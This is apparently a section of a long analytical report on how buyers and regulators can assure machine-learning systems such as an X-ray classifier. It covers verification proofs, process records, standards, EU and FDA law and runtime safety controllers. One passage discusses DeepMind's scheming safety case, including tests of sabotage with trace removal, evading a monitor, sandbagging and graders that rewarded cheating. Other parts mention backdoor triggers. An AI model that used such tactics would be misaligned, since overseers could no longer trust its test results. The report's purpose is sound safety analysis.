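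Most image proofs also start from one particular image. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that correctly classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs. A verifier proved that for 66.0% of them, no change of up to 2 brightness levels in 255 would alter the correct answer. Each proof is certain for its own photograph and the slightly altered versions it covers, but a new photograph will almost never be one of those versions. Using the 66.0% to predict how the network will handle new photographs is ordinary sampling, and distribution shift can make the prediction wrong.

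A hospital could instead run a verifier on each X-ray as it arrives and send any image without a proof to a radiologist first. This method needs no correct label, but a proof shows only that the answer is stable. Some proofs take less than ten seconds, but others are unfinished after 1,000 seconds, so the radiologist might receive many images only because the verifier was slow.

Other researchers try to prove properties for all possible inputs. This already works for some systems with few input variables. For a set of control systems with two to six, three tools proved or disproved safety properties over the whole range of states. Work on global robustness, such as *Differential Zonotopes*, tries to extend proofs beyond small changes to individual images. A classifier that gives more than one answer must have boundaries between answers, where a tiny change to the image switches the result,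 so any global robustness property has to make an exception for images the classifier is unsure about. A limit on how quickly the output can change anywhere would also cover every input, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that for language models such limits reduce accuracy too much and yield guarantees too weak to be worth it.

### The network that actually runs

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 if it subtracts first. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore give slightly different scores. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists such effects among the concerns that arise when engineers implement a trained model in software or hardware.

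The competition organisers had the same problem, because a tool could find a counterexample that narrowly broke a requirement in the tool's own arithmetic but not when the organisers ran the network. They standardised the software version and processor type, and stopped letting such counterexamples overrule another tool's proof. They acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but cannot settle borderline cases for every machine.

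Converting a network for a small device can change it much more. To save memory, engineers may store weights less precisely, so that 0.0371 becomes 0.04. The company's proof then applies to the original network, not the one the hospital is running. A safety margin helps if engineers know how far the conversion can move the output. In the worked example, y is at least 0.3, so a conversion that moves it by no more than 0.05 cannot bring it down to 0.2.

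Some verifiers can also account directly for differences between the network they check and the one that is deployed. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. NNV can check a range of possible weights instead of fixed ones. Verifying the converted network itself is safest, but it may be difficult. One benchmark uses traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly or entirely rounded to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties, and the winner disproved 36.

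### Could the hospital run the proof?

Each tool in the competition received only a network, a formula and a time limit, with no training data or development records. The organisers ran most of the tools on a rented computer with a single graphics processor. A hospital with the weights and some expert help could run the same kind of check on the day of installation. Unless the verifier made an error, there would be no chance of accepting a network that lacks the property, and the hospital would not have to trust the company's claims about training. If a property can be written as a formula and a verifier can prove it, this check meets both conditions for substitution.

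Ashmore and colleagues place formal verification before integration and deployment, which is sensible for a developer, who can still repair the model easily at that stage. But a proof about a trained network still holds in the hospital if the weights and the arithmetic stay the same. The timing of verification therefore matters less than access to the weights, which developers always have and hospitals often lack.

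Access to the weights would also help against some sabotage. The 40-pixel trigger described earlier changes each pixel by at most one brightness level. If a verifier proves that no change of at most one level per pixel can switch the network's label for a given image from "collapsed" to "clear", the trigger cannot work on that image, whatever the trigger's pattern.

The undetectability theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues limits mathematical verification. A backdoored classifier of the kind the theorem covers has a counterexample close to nearly every input, so a correct verifier can rarely prove that it is robust around a given input. If a fast verifier could often prove this for honest classifiers of the same kind, it could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. A fast verifier must therefore usually fail on honest classifiers too.

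Even a hospital that has the weights depends on choices the company made during training. Ladner and colleagues compared the network from the photograph example with a wider version, both trained to make proofs easier. The wider network classified 85.4% of the photographs correctly, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the photographs, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If a hospital discovers on installation day that its verifier cannot finish, only the company can train a network that is easier to verify.

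A company that wants to keep its weights secret could let an independent laboratory verify them and publish a checksum of the file. But if the classifier runs on the company's computers, the hospital has no file to compare. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it, may eventually allow the hospital to confirm that its answers came from the network the laboratory verified. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that takes less than 25 seconds to prove that GPT-2, an early language model, carried out a calculation correctly. Even with a similar proof, the hospital would still rely on the laboratory for evidence that the network is robust.

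## What records of data, training and process add

A verifier needs the classifier's weights and a tester needs only its answers, but neither has to know how the company chose its patients, who labelled the images or how many networks it trained before it picked this one. Reviewers of process evidence study records of these decisions. The records cannot show how often the classifier will miss a collapsed lung, so they are worth having only if they add something to the tests and proofs that can show it.

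### Six stages, from hazard to hospital

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out in detail which records to keep and what each is for. The name is short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages, and the evidence from each stage supports a claim in the safety case. For the X-ray classifier, the stages would look like this:

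| Stage | Claim that the evidence supports | What the company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The classifier meets the safety requirements that fall to it, in a stated setting | Hazards, the hospital's workflow, the types of X-ray machine |
| Requirements | The targets set for the model correctly express those safety requirements | The targets and the doctors' review of them |
| Data | The images used for training, testing and verification are sufficient | Sources, labelling rules, known gaps, which image went into which set |
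| Learning | The company developed the model in a suitable way | Networks tried, settings changed, internal test results |
| Verification | The model meets each target on inputs that played no part in development | Test results and proofs, and how the company kept the test images from the developers |
| Deployment | The installed classifier meets the safety requirements and goes on doing so | Assumptions about the hospital, integration tests, monitoring |

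The first stage starts from a hazard, such as a patient with a collapsed lung whose X-ray is at the bottom of the list. The team decides how much the classifier must do to prevent this, given that a radiologist will eventually read every image, and writes the requirement without mentioning machine learning. The team also has to allow for radiologists who trust the software too much and hurry through unflagged images.

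The team then turns the requirement into targets, such as catching 95% of collapsed lungs. Hawkins and colleagues want these targets to reflect harm, because mistakes that count equally in an accuracy score can do very different amounts of it. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph loses a little time, but one that reads it as 70 mph may kill somebody. Similarly, the company could set a stricter target for large collapses than for small ones.

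*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compares the practice of two makers of medical software with AMLAS. One company's software reads mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients will need unplanned hospital care. Both set performance targets and mostly treated a model that met them as safe, without explicitly deriving the targets from hazards in the wider system. The second company wanted its model to miss no patient who went on to suffer an extreme event such as death. No amount of testing can show that a model will never miss such a patient, and a reviewer could notice this by reading the requirement.

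At the data stage of AMLAS, engineers check whether the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To check completeness, they list the ways inputs vary and look for combinations with no examples. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and engineers who count the examples may find no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Balance concerns how much of the data comes from each group. Hawkins and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 93.6% of the patients in the training data for a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure were male.

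A hospital can use a company's records to plan its own tests. If the log shows few training images from portable machines, the hospital can search its own archive for images from these machines and test the system on them first, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

During the learning stage, the company logs its decisions and the reasons for them. People independent of the developers then verify the chosen model on images the developers have never seen. They pick difficult cases, because their job is to make the model fail. The developers must not learn which images these are, since they could then train a model to handle those images without fixing the general fault.

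The last stage covers installation and use. The 2025 version of the method, described in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), adds a log of the assumptions that developers made about the hardware, the software and the setting. The team checks these assumptions at installation and keeps checking them afterwards. The paper mentions a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that had gone through AMLAS. Once the tool was in clinical trials and use, a hazard emerged that the design stages had missed. The tool could detect cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, and the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

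In AMLAS, the claim that a model meets its targets rests on the tests and proofs from the verification stage. The records from the data and learning stages give people reasons to trust those results, but they don't justify accepting the model on their own. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements.

### When test images leak into training

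Data leakage shows how a record can matter more than a good test score. Hawkins and colleagues define it as exposing the internal test data to the development process. This can happen without any intent to cheat.

Suppose the company has two X-rays of every patient and divides the images at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. For 75% of the test images, the same patient's other X-ray is then in the training set. With *k* images per patient and a fraction *q* of all images set aside for testing, the proportion is about

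1 − q^(k − 1)

which comes to 94% for three images per patient.

Now suppose the network catches 99% of collapsed lungs in patients it has trained on, partly because it has memorised what their chests look like, but only 85% in new patients. The test reports a sensitivity of

0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 85% = 95.5%

and the classifier passes its 95% target, although it will miss 15 of every 100 collapses at a hospital it has never seen. A bigger test doesn't help if the company divides the images in the same way. With 10,000 collapsed lungs in the test set, the 95% interval would run from 95.1% to 95.9%, which is a very precise estimate of the wrong number. A reviewer who has the list of patients in each set can find the overlap with a simple search.

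The hospital's own trial on new patients would find this fault too, because it rejects the classifier at the 13th miss. A classifier that misses 15% of collapses would reach that point after about 87 collapses, or roughly six weeks at 100 X-rays a day. So leakage misleads people who rely on the company's release test, or who test on old images that the company may have used, but not a hospital that collects fresh ones. For this fault, the record's only advantage over a good acceptance test is that it saves the hospital six weeks and lets it avoid a bad purchase.

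Choosing between models can leak information more slowly. If the company trains 20 networks that each have a true detection rate of 93% for collapsed lungs, and tests them all on the same 400 cases, chance alone makes the measured rates vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best network would score about 95.4%. Networks trained on the same images tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the real effect smaller. Anybody who sees only the best score cannot tell whether the company tried one network or 20. The development log records how many it tried, and AMLAS limits the effect by requiring a separate set of images for verification.

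These examples assume that the company keeps honest records. A company that wanted to hide an overlap could supply a false list of patients, so a careful reviewer compares the list with the image files.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation has relied on process evidence for decades. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They cannot do this with a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement.

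The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this problem. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard would need before engineers could put learned components into safety-critical aircraft and ground systems. The committee then began writing one, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September that year. The draft's title describes it as a process standard for development and certification approval.

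In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE also plans two companion documents for June 2027, one with supporting information and one on any gaps in how the standard handles reinforcement learning. Makers of aircraft systems that learn by trial and error may therefore have to wait longer for full guidance than makers of image classifiers.

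The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model replace the code tracing used for ordinary software. The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work together with a person. The paper is guidance and does not by itself bind manufacturers.

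Carmakers have the same difficulty with ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues cite an assessment of how far the standard applies to learned software, which recommended that it explicitly address the stages of machine learning, with tools made for them. In 2024, ISO published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS supported that work, and that a car's safety case also needs standards that cover the whole vehicle, such as ISO 21448, which deals with systems that are unsafe even when they work as designed.

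The aviation draft is part of a route to certification, so its records will go to an authority that can refuse approval. An ISO specification for carmakers describes how to build a safety argument but does not give anyone the power to reject it. In both industries, the records accompany tests and do not replace them.

### Does a better process make a safer product?

A company can follow all six stages of AMLAS and still sell a bad classifier. Comparing the failure rates of systems built with and without AMLAS would help show whether it works, but Paterson and colleagues report no such comparison. They describe its use on a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, on emergency brakes that respond to pedestrians and on a wildfire alert. These projects show that engineers can apply the method to quite different systems. Paterson and colleagues claim only some evidence that it is applicable,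 and they say that further case studies are under way.

Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS is clearly useful in healthcare, but their review is no substitute for data on product failures. They relied on three one-hour workshops with each of two companies, and asked how the companies worked, not how often their products failed. The review's authors include employees of two health technology companies and Ibrahim Habli, who helped to develop AMLAS.

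The ten eye-disease networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested would have had practically identical records, although their accuracy on a new type of camera varied. Reviewers could have learned from those records that the training procedure tends to produce unpredictable networks, which is useful, but they could not have told which of the ten to buy.

A record is stronger evidence of a good classifier when bad projects can rarely produce it. Suppose nine in ten good classifiers come with tidy logs, and so do eight in ten bad ones. Tidy logs then multiply the odds that a classifier is good by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. By the earlier conversion between development evidence and tests, about 120 tests without a failure would raise the odds as much, if a bad model fails once in 1,000 images. A hospital can run that many in little more than a day. If nine in ten good projects but only one in ten bad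 ones could produce the record, it would multiply the odds by nine, equivalent to about 2,200 tests. Nobody involved in the published uses of AMLAS has measured these proportions, so an assessor has to guess them.

There are better data on single steps. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labeled the data for a model. The model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication. If the new labels were used in training, they improved the model, but if they were used only as the answer key, the original test had marked many correct answers as wrong. In either case, someone who knew how the original labels were produced would have had good reason to doubt the first result.

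Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments gives similar evidence for language models, since the model trained in them became more willing to attack simulated systems. Both studies link a particular fault in the process to a particular result, so they support checking for those faults. They provide much less evidence about whether a company with a certified process makes safer products in general.

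Supporters of process evidence can also answer that nobody can measure whether a better process has achieved the very low failure probabilities needed in the most dangerous systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites work by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby and agrees with Butler and Finelli that black-box testing alone cannot establish a failure probability of about one in a billion. Years of service across many aircraft can provide some evidence about ordinary software, but learned components do not yet have that history.

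Process evidence is hardest to check where people need it most. The case for it is strongest when a record rules out a specific flaw in a test, such as the same patients appearing in both the training and test data. Such a record is useful even if good practice doesn't generally lead to safe products, because the test result would mean little if the flaw were present.

### The dispute over frontier safety cases

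AMLAS deals mainly with models that classify or predict, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their main concern. Safety cases for frontier AI developed separately. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues and Marie Buhl and colleagues published two influential proposals for assessing whether a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. According to Feakins and colleagues, Clymer's group focused on deployment decisions but noted that developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl's group briefly discussed steps throughout a system's life. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later built on Clymer's framework.

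Feakins and colleagues call a justification that starts at deployment insufficient. Both proposals recommend safety cases partly because industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them, but engineers in those industries begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. One of Feakins and colleagues' arguments is that frontier developers who abandon this practice can no longer cite those industries in support of the method. This is a fair criticism of the reasons given for the proposals, but it doesn't show that a test at deployment gives the wrong answer, and a developer could address it by dropping the comparison.

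Their own example shows more clearly what earlier evidence could add. In it, a model might help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model's knowledge comes partly from its pretraining data, which is too large for developers to clean completely. Developers therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and name a person who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. At each step they record what they did and why it was not enough. If a tester finds only that the finished model refuses, she cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained not to share it. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights could train the refusals away. Records of what the developers removed from the data would help her tell, but so would testing the model with its refusals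 switched off.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a later paper by Hilton and colleagues, which implies that arguments about an organisation and its training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think a more capable model needs a safer organisation around it. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, since OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the break-in and did not act on them effectively.

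### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear example of an argument from tests of the finished model. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
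- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or lacks enough situational awareness, because it did badly on tests of each.

If the first part is true, lacking either ability is enough. DeepMind based the second part on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review* reports how six outsiders examined this case, each for about one day a week over three months. Stephen Barrett led the work, and the team included Bloomfield, who helped create the review method. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument along with its tests. But they found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. They counted about three distinct tests in the suite.

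Only two of the stealth tests impressed the reviewers. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for sabotage, use it and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini's poor results on both were real evidence that it lacked stealth. A third test gave weak evidence of stealth, because models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly at the abilities DeepMind had tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

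DeepMind could fix much of this with better tests, so these findings alone do not show a need for process evidence. The same is true of the reviewers' challenge to the first part of the argument. They point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it installed faulty code. Neither accident required stealth. The reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion, which CrowdStrike's losses exceeded, though Knight's did not. A scheming model might therefore be able to cause severe harm with a single change that looks like a careless mistake.

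### Four ways a case built on tests can fail

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues in an appendix against relying on product evidence alone. It says that a safety case based only on such evidence cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. It names four ways in which such a case can fail, and considers any one of them enough to undermine confidence in the deployment decision.

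Poor configuration management makes it hard to know which version of a system is in use and what has changed. Developers update frontier models between major releases, and a test of one version guarantees nothing about the next. DeepMind's safety framework has a related weakness. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any models it develops before the next scheduled test will also stay below the danger level. This safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, but the reviewers point out that developers are actively working to improve some of them. A record of that work would help people judge how long a test result remains valid.

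A case can also fail because the testing software is faulty. A model used inside the company might be able to alter that software. OpenAI's hacking test had a milder fault, a grader that gave agents credit for cheating. Without independent checks on the software, a low score might reflect a broken test.

The third failure is in governance. A safety case may depend on people supervising the model closely, but no test of the model can show that they will still do so next year under commercial pressure. The reviewers therefore want to know who has the authority to stop a deployment. DeepMind says the economic incentive to weaken supervision could defeat its argument, but its safety case includes no commitment that would prevent supervision from being weakened.

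Finally, the people who run the tests may lack the necessary skills, or may work in a company that discourages reporting bad news. DeepMind's paper says readers should take some of its comparisons with humans "with a pinch of salt" and calls some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers think formal competence requirements for staff would have caught such weaknesses before anybody used the results as safety evidence. This is their weakest example, because DeepMind's researchers had noticed and disclosed the problems.

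Little of this concerns how DeepMind trained Gemini. An auditor could check version control, the testing software, the power to stop a deployment and the competence of the staff without reading the training logs. The appendix makes a good case that people need to know about the organisation that tests and runs a model, but a much weaker case that they need records of the model's data and training, which is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want.

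### What the defenders can answer

DeepMind's best reply is that its case had a limited purpose. The case covers internal deployment, and its argument concerns severe harm from scheming, though the headline claim is broader. DeepMind also lists its own objections to the argument and expects it to hold only in the near future. The reviewers could not tell whether the case was a research exercise or had been used to decide on a deployment, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. If it was research, leaving out a chapter on governance is hardly a fault.

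This reply is weaker if people did rely on the case. DeepMind's paper does not say which teams "internal deployment" includes, and Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model that helps a few researchers write code can do much less harm than one that helps maintain Android.

Defenders can also argue, on more principled grounds, that records of how a model acquired its aims seem irrelevant to a claim about what it is unable to do. DeepMind argues that the model could not do severe harm even if it were already misaligned. If a reviewer found in the logs that training had rewarded deception, DeepMind could accept the finding and keep its conclusion, because a model that cannot carry out a plan is harmless in that respect, whatever its aims.

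Training records become relevant again when a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because a model rewarded for deception in training would be more likely to do this. The reviewers complain that DeepMind neither ruled out sandbagging nor took measures against it. The inability argument therefore needs training records unless other evidence shows that the model was performing as well as it could.

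Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the value of safety cases altogether. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone assigned to write a convincing argument for safety may stop looking for reasons against it. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for this danger, where a document exists only to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case makes people gather evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's objection applies to any polished argument, whether it rests on late testing or on a long file of training logs that nobody reads critically, so it is not a reason to prefer late testing to early records.

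Outside review is one remedy, but it takes time. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on a single published case, with little help from DeepMind and no access to its internal records. They acknowledge that developers under commercial pressure will ask for faster reviews, and leave open whether reviewers could provide them.

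## Installing a model whose development cannot be inspected

DeepMind's reviewers could at least work from a published safety case. A hospital that buys the X-ray classifier usually receives the software, a manual and a certificate, and a manufacturer that builds another company's model into its own product may get little more. Both can run tests, but what else they can find out depends partly on what the law requires the developer to disclose, and to whom.

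### What European law requires, and who sees it

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. The X-ray company would then be a provider and the hospital a deployer.

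Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act requires the provider to test the system during development as appropriate, and always before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the main rule of Article 10, which covers data. For systems that do not learn from data, the Act's quality criteria apply only to the testing data. Developers of a learned system must also use training and validation data that meet the criteria, so lawmakers evidently did not think that good testing data made up for bad training data.

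Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets these last two requirements as resilience against anything that disrupts performance, and is meant to help the people who still have to write the standards and measurement methods. Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for things such as design, testing and data handling. Small companies may use a simpler one, but the Omnibus still requires it to be rigorous enough for the AI system to comply.

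Most of this evidence never reaches the hospital. The provider writes its technical documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products before sale. The hospital gets instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to *Article 13*, a copy of the legal text published by the law firm activeMind.legal.

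The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, in return, to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the company and the authorities. The article does not entitle the hospital to see how the company developed the model.

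A manufacturer has more rights. If it wants to include the classifier in an X-ray workstation that is a high-risk system, it and the classifier's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one can also demand help from the original provider, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines.

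Under European law, somebody outside the company usually examines the development of a medical classifier, and the hospital relies on that person's judgement. This is a reasonable way to run a market, but it doesn't replace verification during development with testing at deployment, because a hospital that trusts the examiner's certificate is still relying indirectly on evidence from development.

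### When the duties begin

These rules do not yet apply to the X-ray company. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices. The hospital's duties under Article 26 start on the same dates. Until then, the ordinary law on medical devices applies.

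Even after August 2028, many hospitals will buy models that the rules do not cover. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could buy a classifier in 2031 that first went on sale in 2027, and the Act would not require its maker to give the hospital anything. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may help some public hospitals.

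A significant change to the design ends the exemption. This is sensible, because a changed model needs new evidence, but it could lead a company to delay an improvement that would bring the model under the Act.

The duties may also become lighter before they begin. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and the AI Act's requirements can be limited in those areas. The Omnibus has already removed machinery from the products to which the Act applies directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, so makers of factory robots will have to look for their duties in that law.

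### What American regulators see

In the United States, too, the regulator sees more than the hospital does. A company usually sends the FDA a marketing submission before it sells an AI device. Most devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo, and the riskiest devices go through premarket approval. Quality-system rules also require makers of most devices to control and document their design work. FDA inspectors can ask for those records, but customers have no such right.

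The FDA's most detailed advice on AI is not binding. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) was still marked as a draft in July 2026, and the agency had put its completion on the B-list of its guidance agenda. According to the FDA's announcement, the draft recommends what a submission should contain and how to manage a device from design to maintenance.

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes an example of a model card (a short standard description of a model) and an example of a 510(k) summary that contains one. The FDA publishes 510(k) summaries, so a hospital could read about a device's data and performance before planning its own tests. A model card is only a summary, though, so a hospital could not use it to search for patients who appear in both the training and the test images.

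### Software of unknown provenance

Engineers built products around undocumented components long before they used neural networks. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, calls such a component software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers both ready-made software not developed for medical devices, such as an ordinary operating system, and older software without adequate development records.

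For devices whose failure could injure someone, the standard requires the manufacturer to write down what it needs the component to do and what hardware and software the component needs to work. The manufacturer must also record the component's exact version, consider how a failure of the component could hurt a patient, read the supplier's published list of known faults, and build in protection where necessary. Then it tests the component as part of the complete device. It does not have to reconstruct the component's missing records.

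An operating system is a precedent for using a component whose development nobody can inspect, but it only partly fits a learned system. An operating system's fault list may include a freeze when the disk is full, which an engineer can design around. A trained network has no such fault in its code to list. The equivalent would be a statement that the network often misses small lung collapses on images from portable machines, which the supplier knows only if somebody has tested for it. The manufacturer also cannot write a complete requirement for the classifier, although it could for a component that adds up doses.

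The main protection against failures of SOUP is therefore the design of the system around it. The workstation's maker could keep every X-ray on the radiologist's list whatever the classifier's output, so that if the classifier misses a collapse, the radiologist still reads the X-ray, but later. This limits the harm from any failure of the network, including failures nobody has anticipated.

### Counting failure-free hours

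A supplier that will not share its development records may point to years of trouble-free service instead. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, allows such "proven in use" arguments. At level 3 of the standard's four safety levels, a function that runs continuously must not fail dangerously more than about once in 10 million hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out what such an argument needs. By the 3/n rule, a limit of one failure in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure for 95% confidence, or 46 million for 99%. They describe a customer with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, who wants to use it at level 3. That looks like plenty, but they list several conditions, and the number means little unless all of them hold:

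- The new use must present inputs with the same probabilities as the old one.
- People must have noticed and recorded every failure, including failures hidden by other failures.
- The output must depend only on the current input, or the software must return to a known starting state after each task.
- The chance of failure must stay constant over time.
- Nothing unrecorded in the surroundings may have affected the results.

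Two of their examples show how these conditions fail in practice. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's service record usually leaves out such episodes because they do not count as normal operation. If a new user's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail despite its perfect record. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

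Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new inputs must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. They also suggest that the same sequences of inputs would have to occur again, which is stricter than necessary. A random sample of X-rays supports a claim about future X-rays even though no image recurs. Similar distributions are enough if somebody can bound the difference, because the failure rate in the new use is then at most *d* + 3/*n*, as with tests that a model can recognise. But at level 3, *d* would have to be well below one in 10 million, so for the most demanding uses the distributions do have to be nearly identical.

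A fixed image classifier easily meets the condition about state, since its score for one X-ray does not depend on the last. It has much more trouble with the detection of failures. Suppose the company says that its classifier has read 5 million X-rays in other hospitals and that nobody has reported a dangerous mistake. If users noticed and reported every mistake, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 0.6 in a million. If they report only a fraction *r* of the mistakes, with each mistake equally likely to be reported, the limit becomes

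p ≤ 3 / (r × n)

If one mistake in 100 is reported, this is 3 / 50,000, or about one in 17,000. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung two hours late may never think to tell the company, so *r* could easily be that low. The record also covers only the version that produced it, so if a company has updated the network four times since 2022, its record is split into five shorter ones.

Service history can still be evidence that frequent, obvious failures are unlikely, and it may reveal crashes that a short trial would miss. However, Ladkin and Littlewood say that neither statistical evidence nor knowledge of the design is often enough by itself. Besides the statistics, assessors usually need to know the software's design and requirements, which a closed model's supplier keeps to itself. Ladkin and Littlewood also find it odd that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target but then recommends development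 methods for the software instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that it meets the target.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A buyer who cannot establish that a model is safe may be able to make its mistakes harmless. One well-known method is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, but a switch gives control to a simple, verified one before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover.

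Imagine that a manufacturer buys a closed network to steer a delivery cart through hospital corridors. The simple controller can only brake. Every *T* seconds, the switch looks at the cart's speed *v* and its distance *D* from the nearest fixed obstacle. It leaves the network in control only if

D ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2b)

where *A* is the cart's greatest possible acceleration and *b* is its braking deceleration. The first two terms are the furthest the cart can travel before the next check if the network accelerates as hard as it can. The last is the distance it then needs to stop.

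With a speed of 2 m/s, checks every 0.1 seconds, an acceleration of at most 1 m/s² and braking at 2 m/s², the right-hand side is

0.2 + 0.005 + 1.1025 = 1.31 m

If the obstacle is at least that far away, the cart can still stop after a tenth of a second of the worst commands the network could give. Then the switch checks again. If the distance is now too short, the brake takes over, and the previous check guarantees that there is still room to stop. The cart therefore never hits a fixed obstacle, whatever the network does, and the proof does not depend on how the network was trained.

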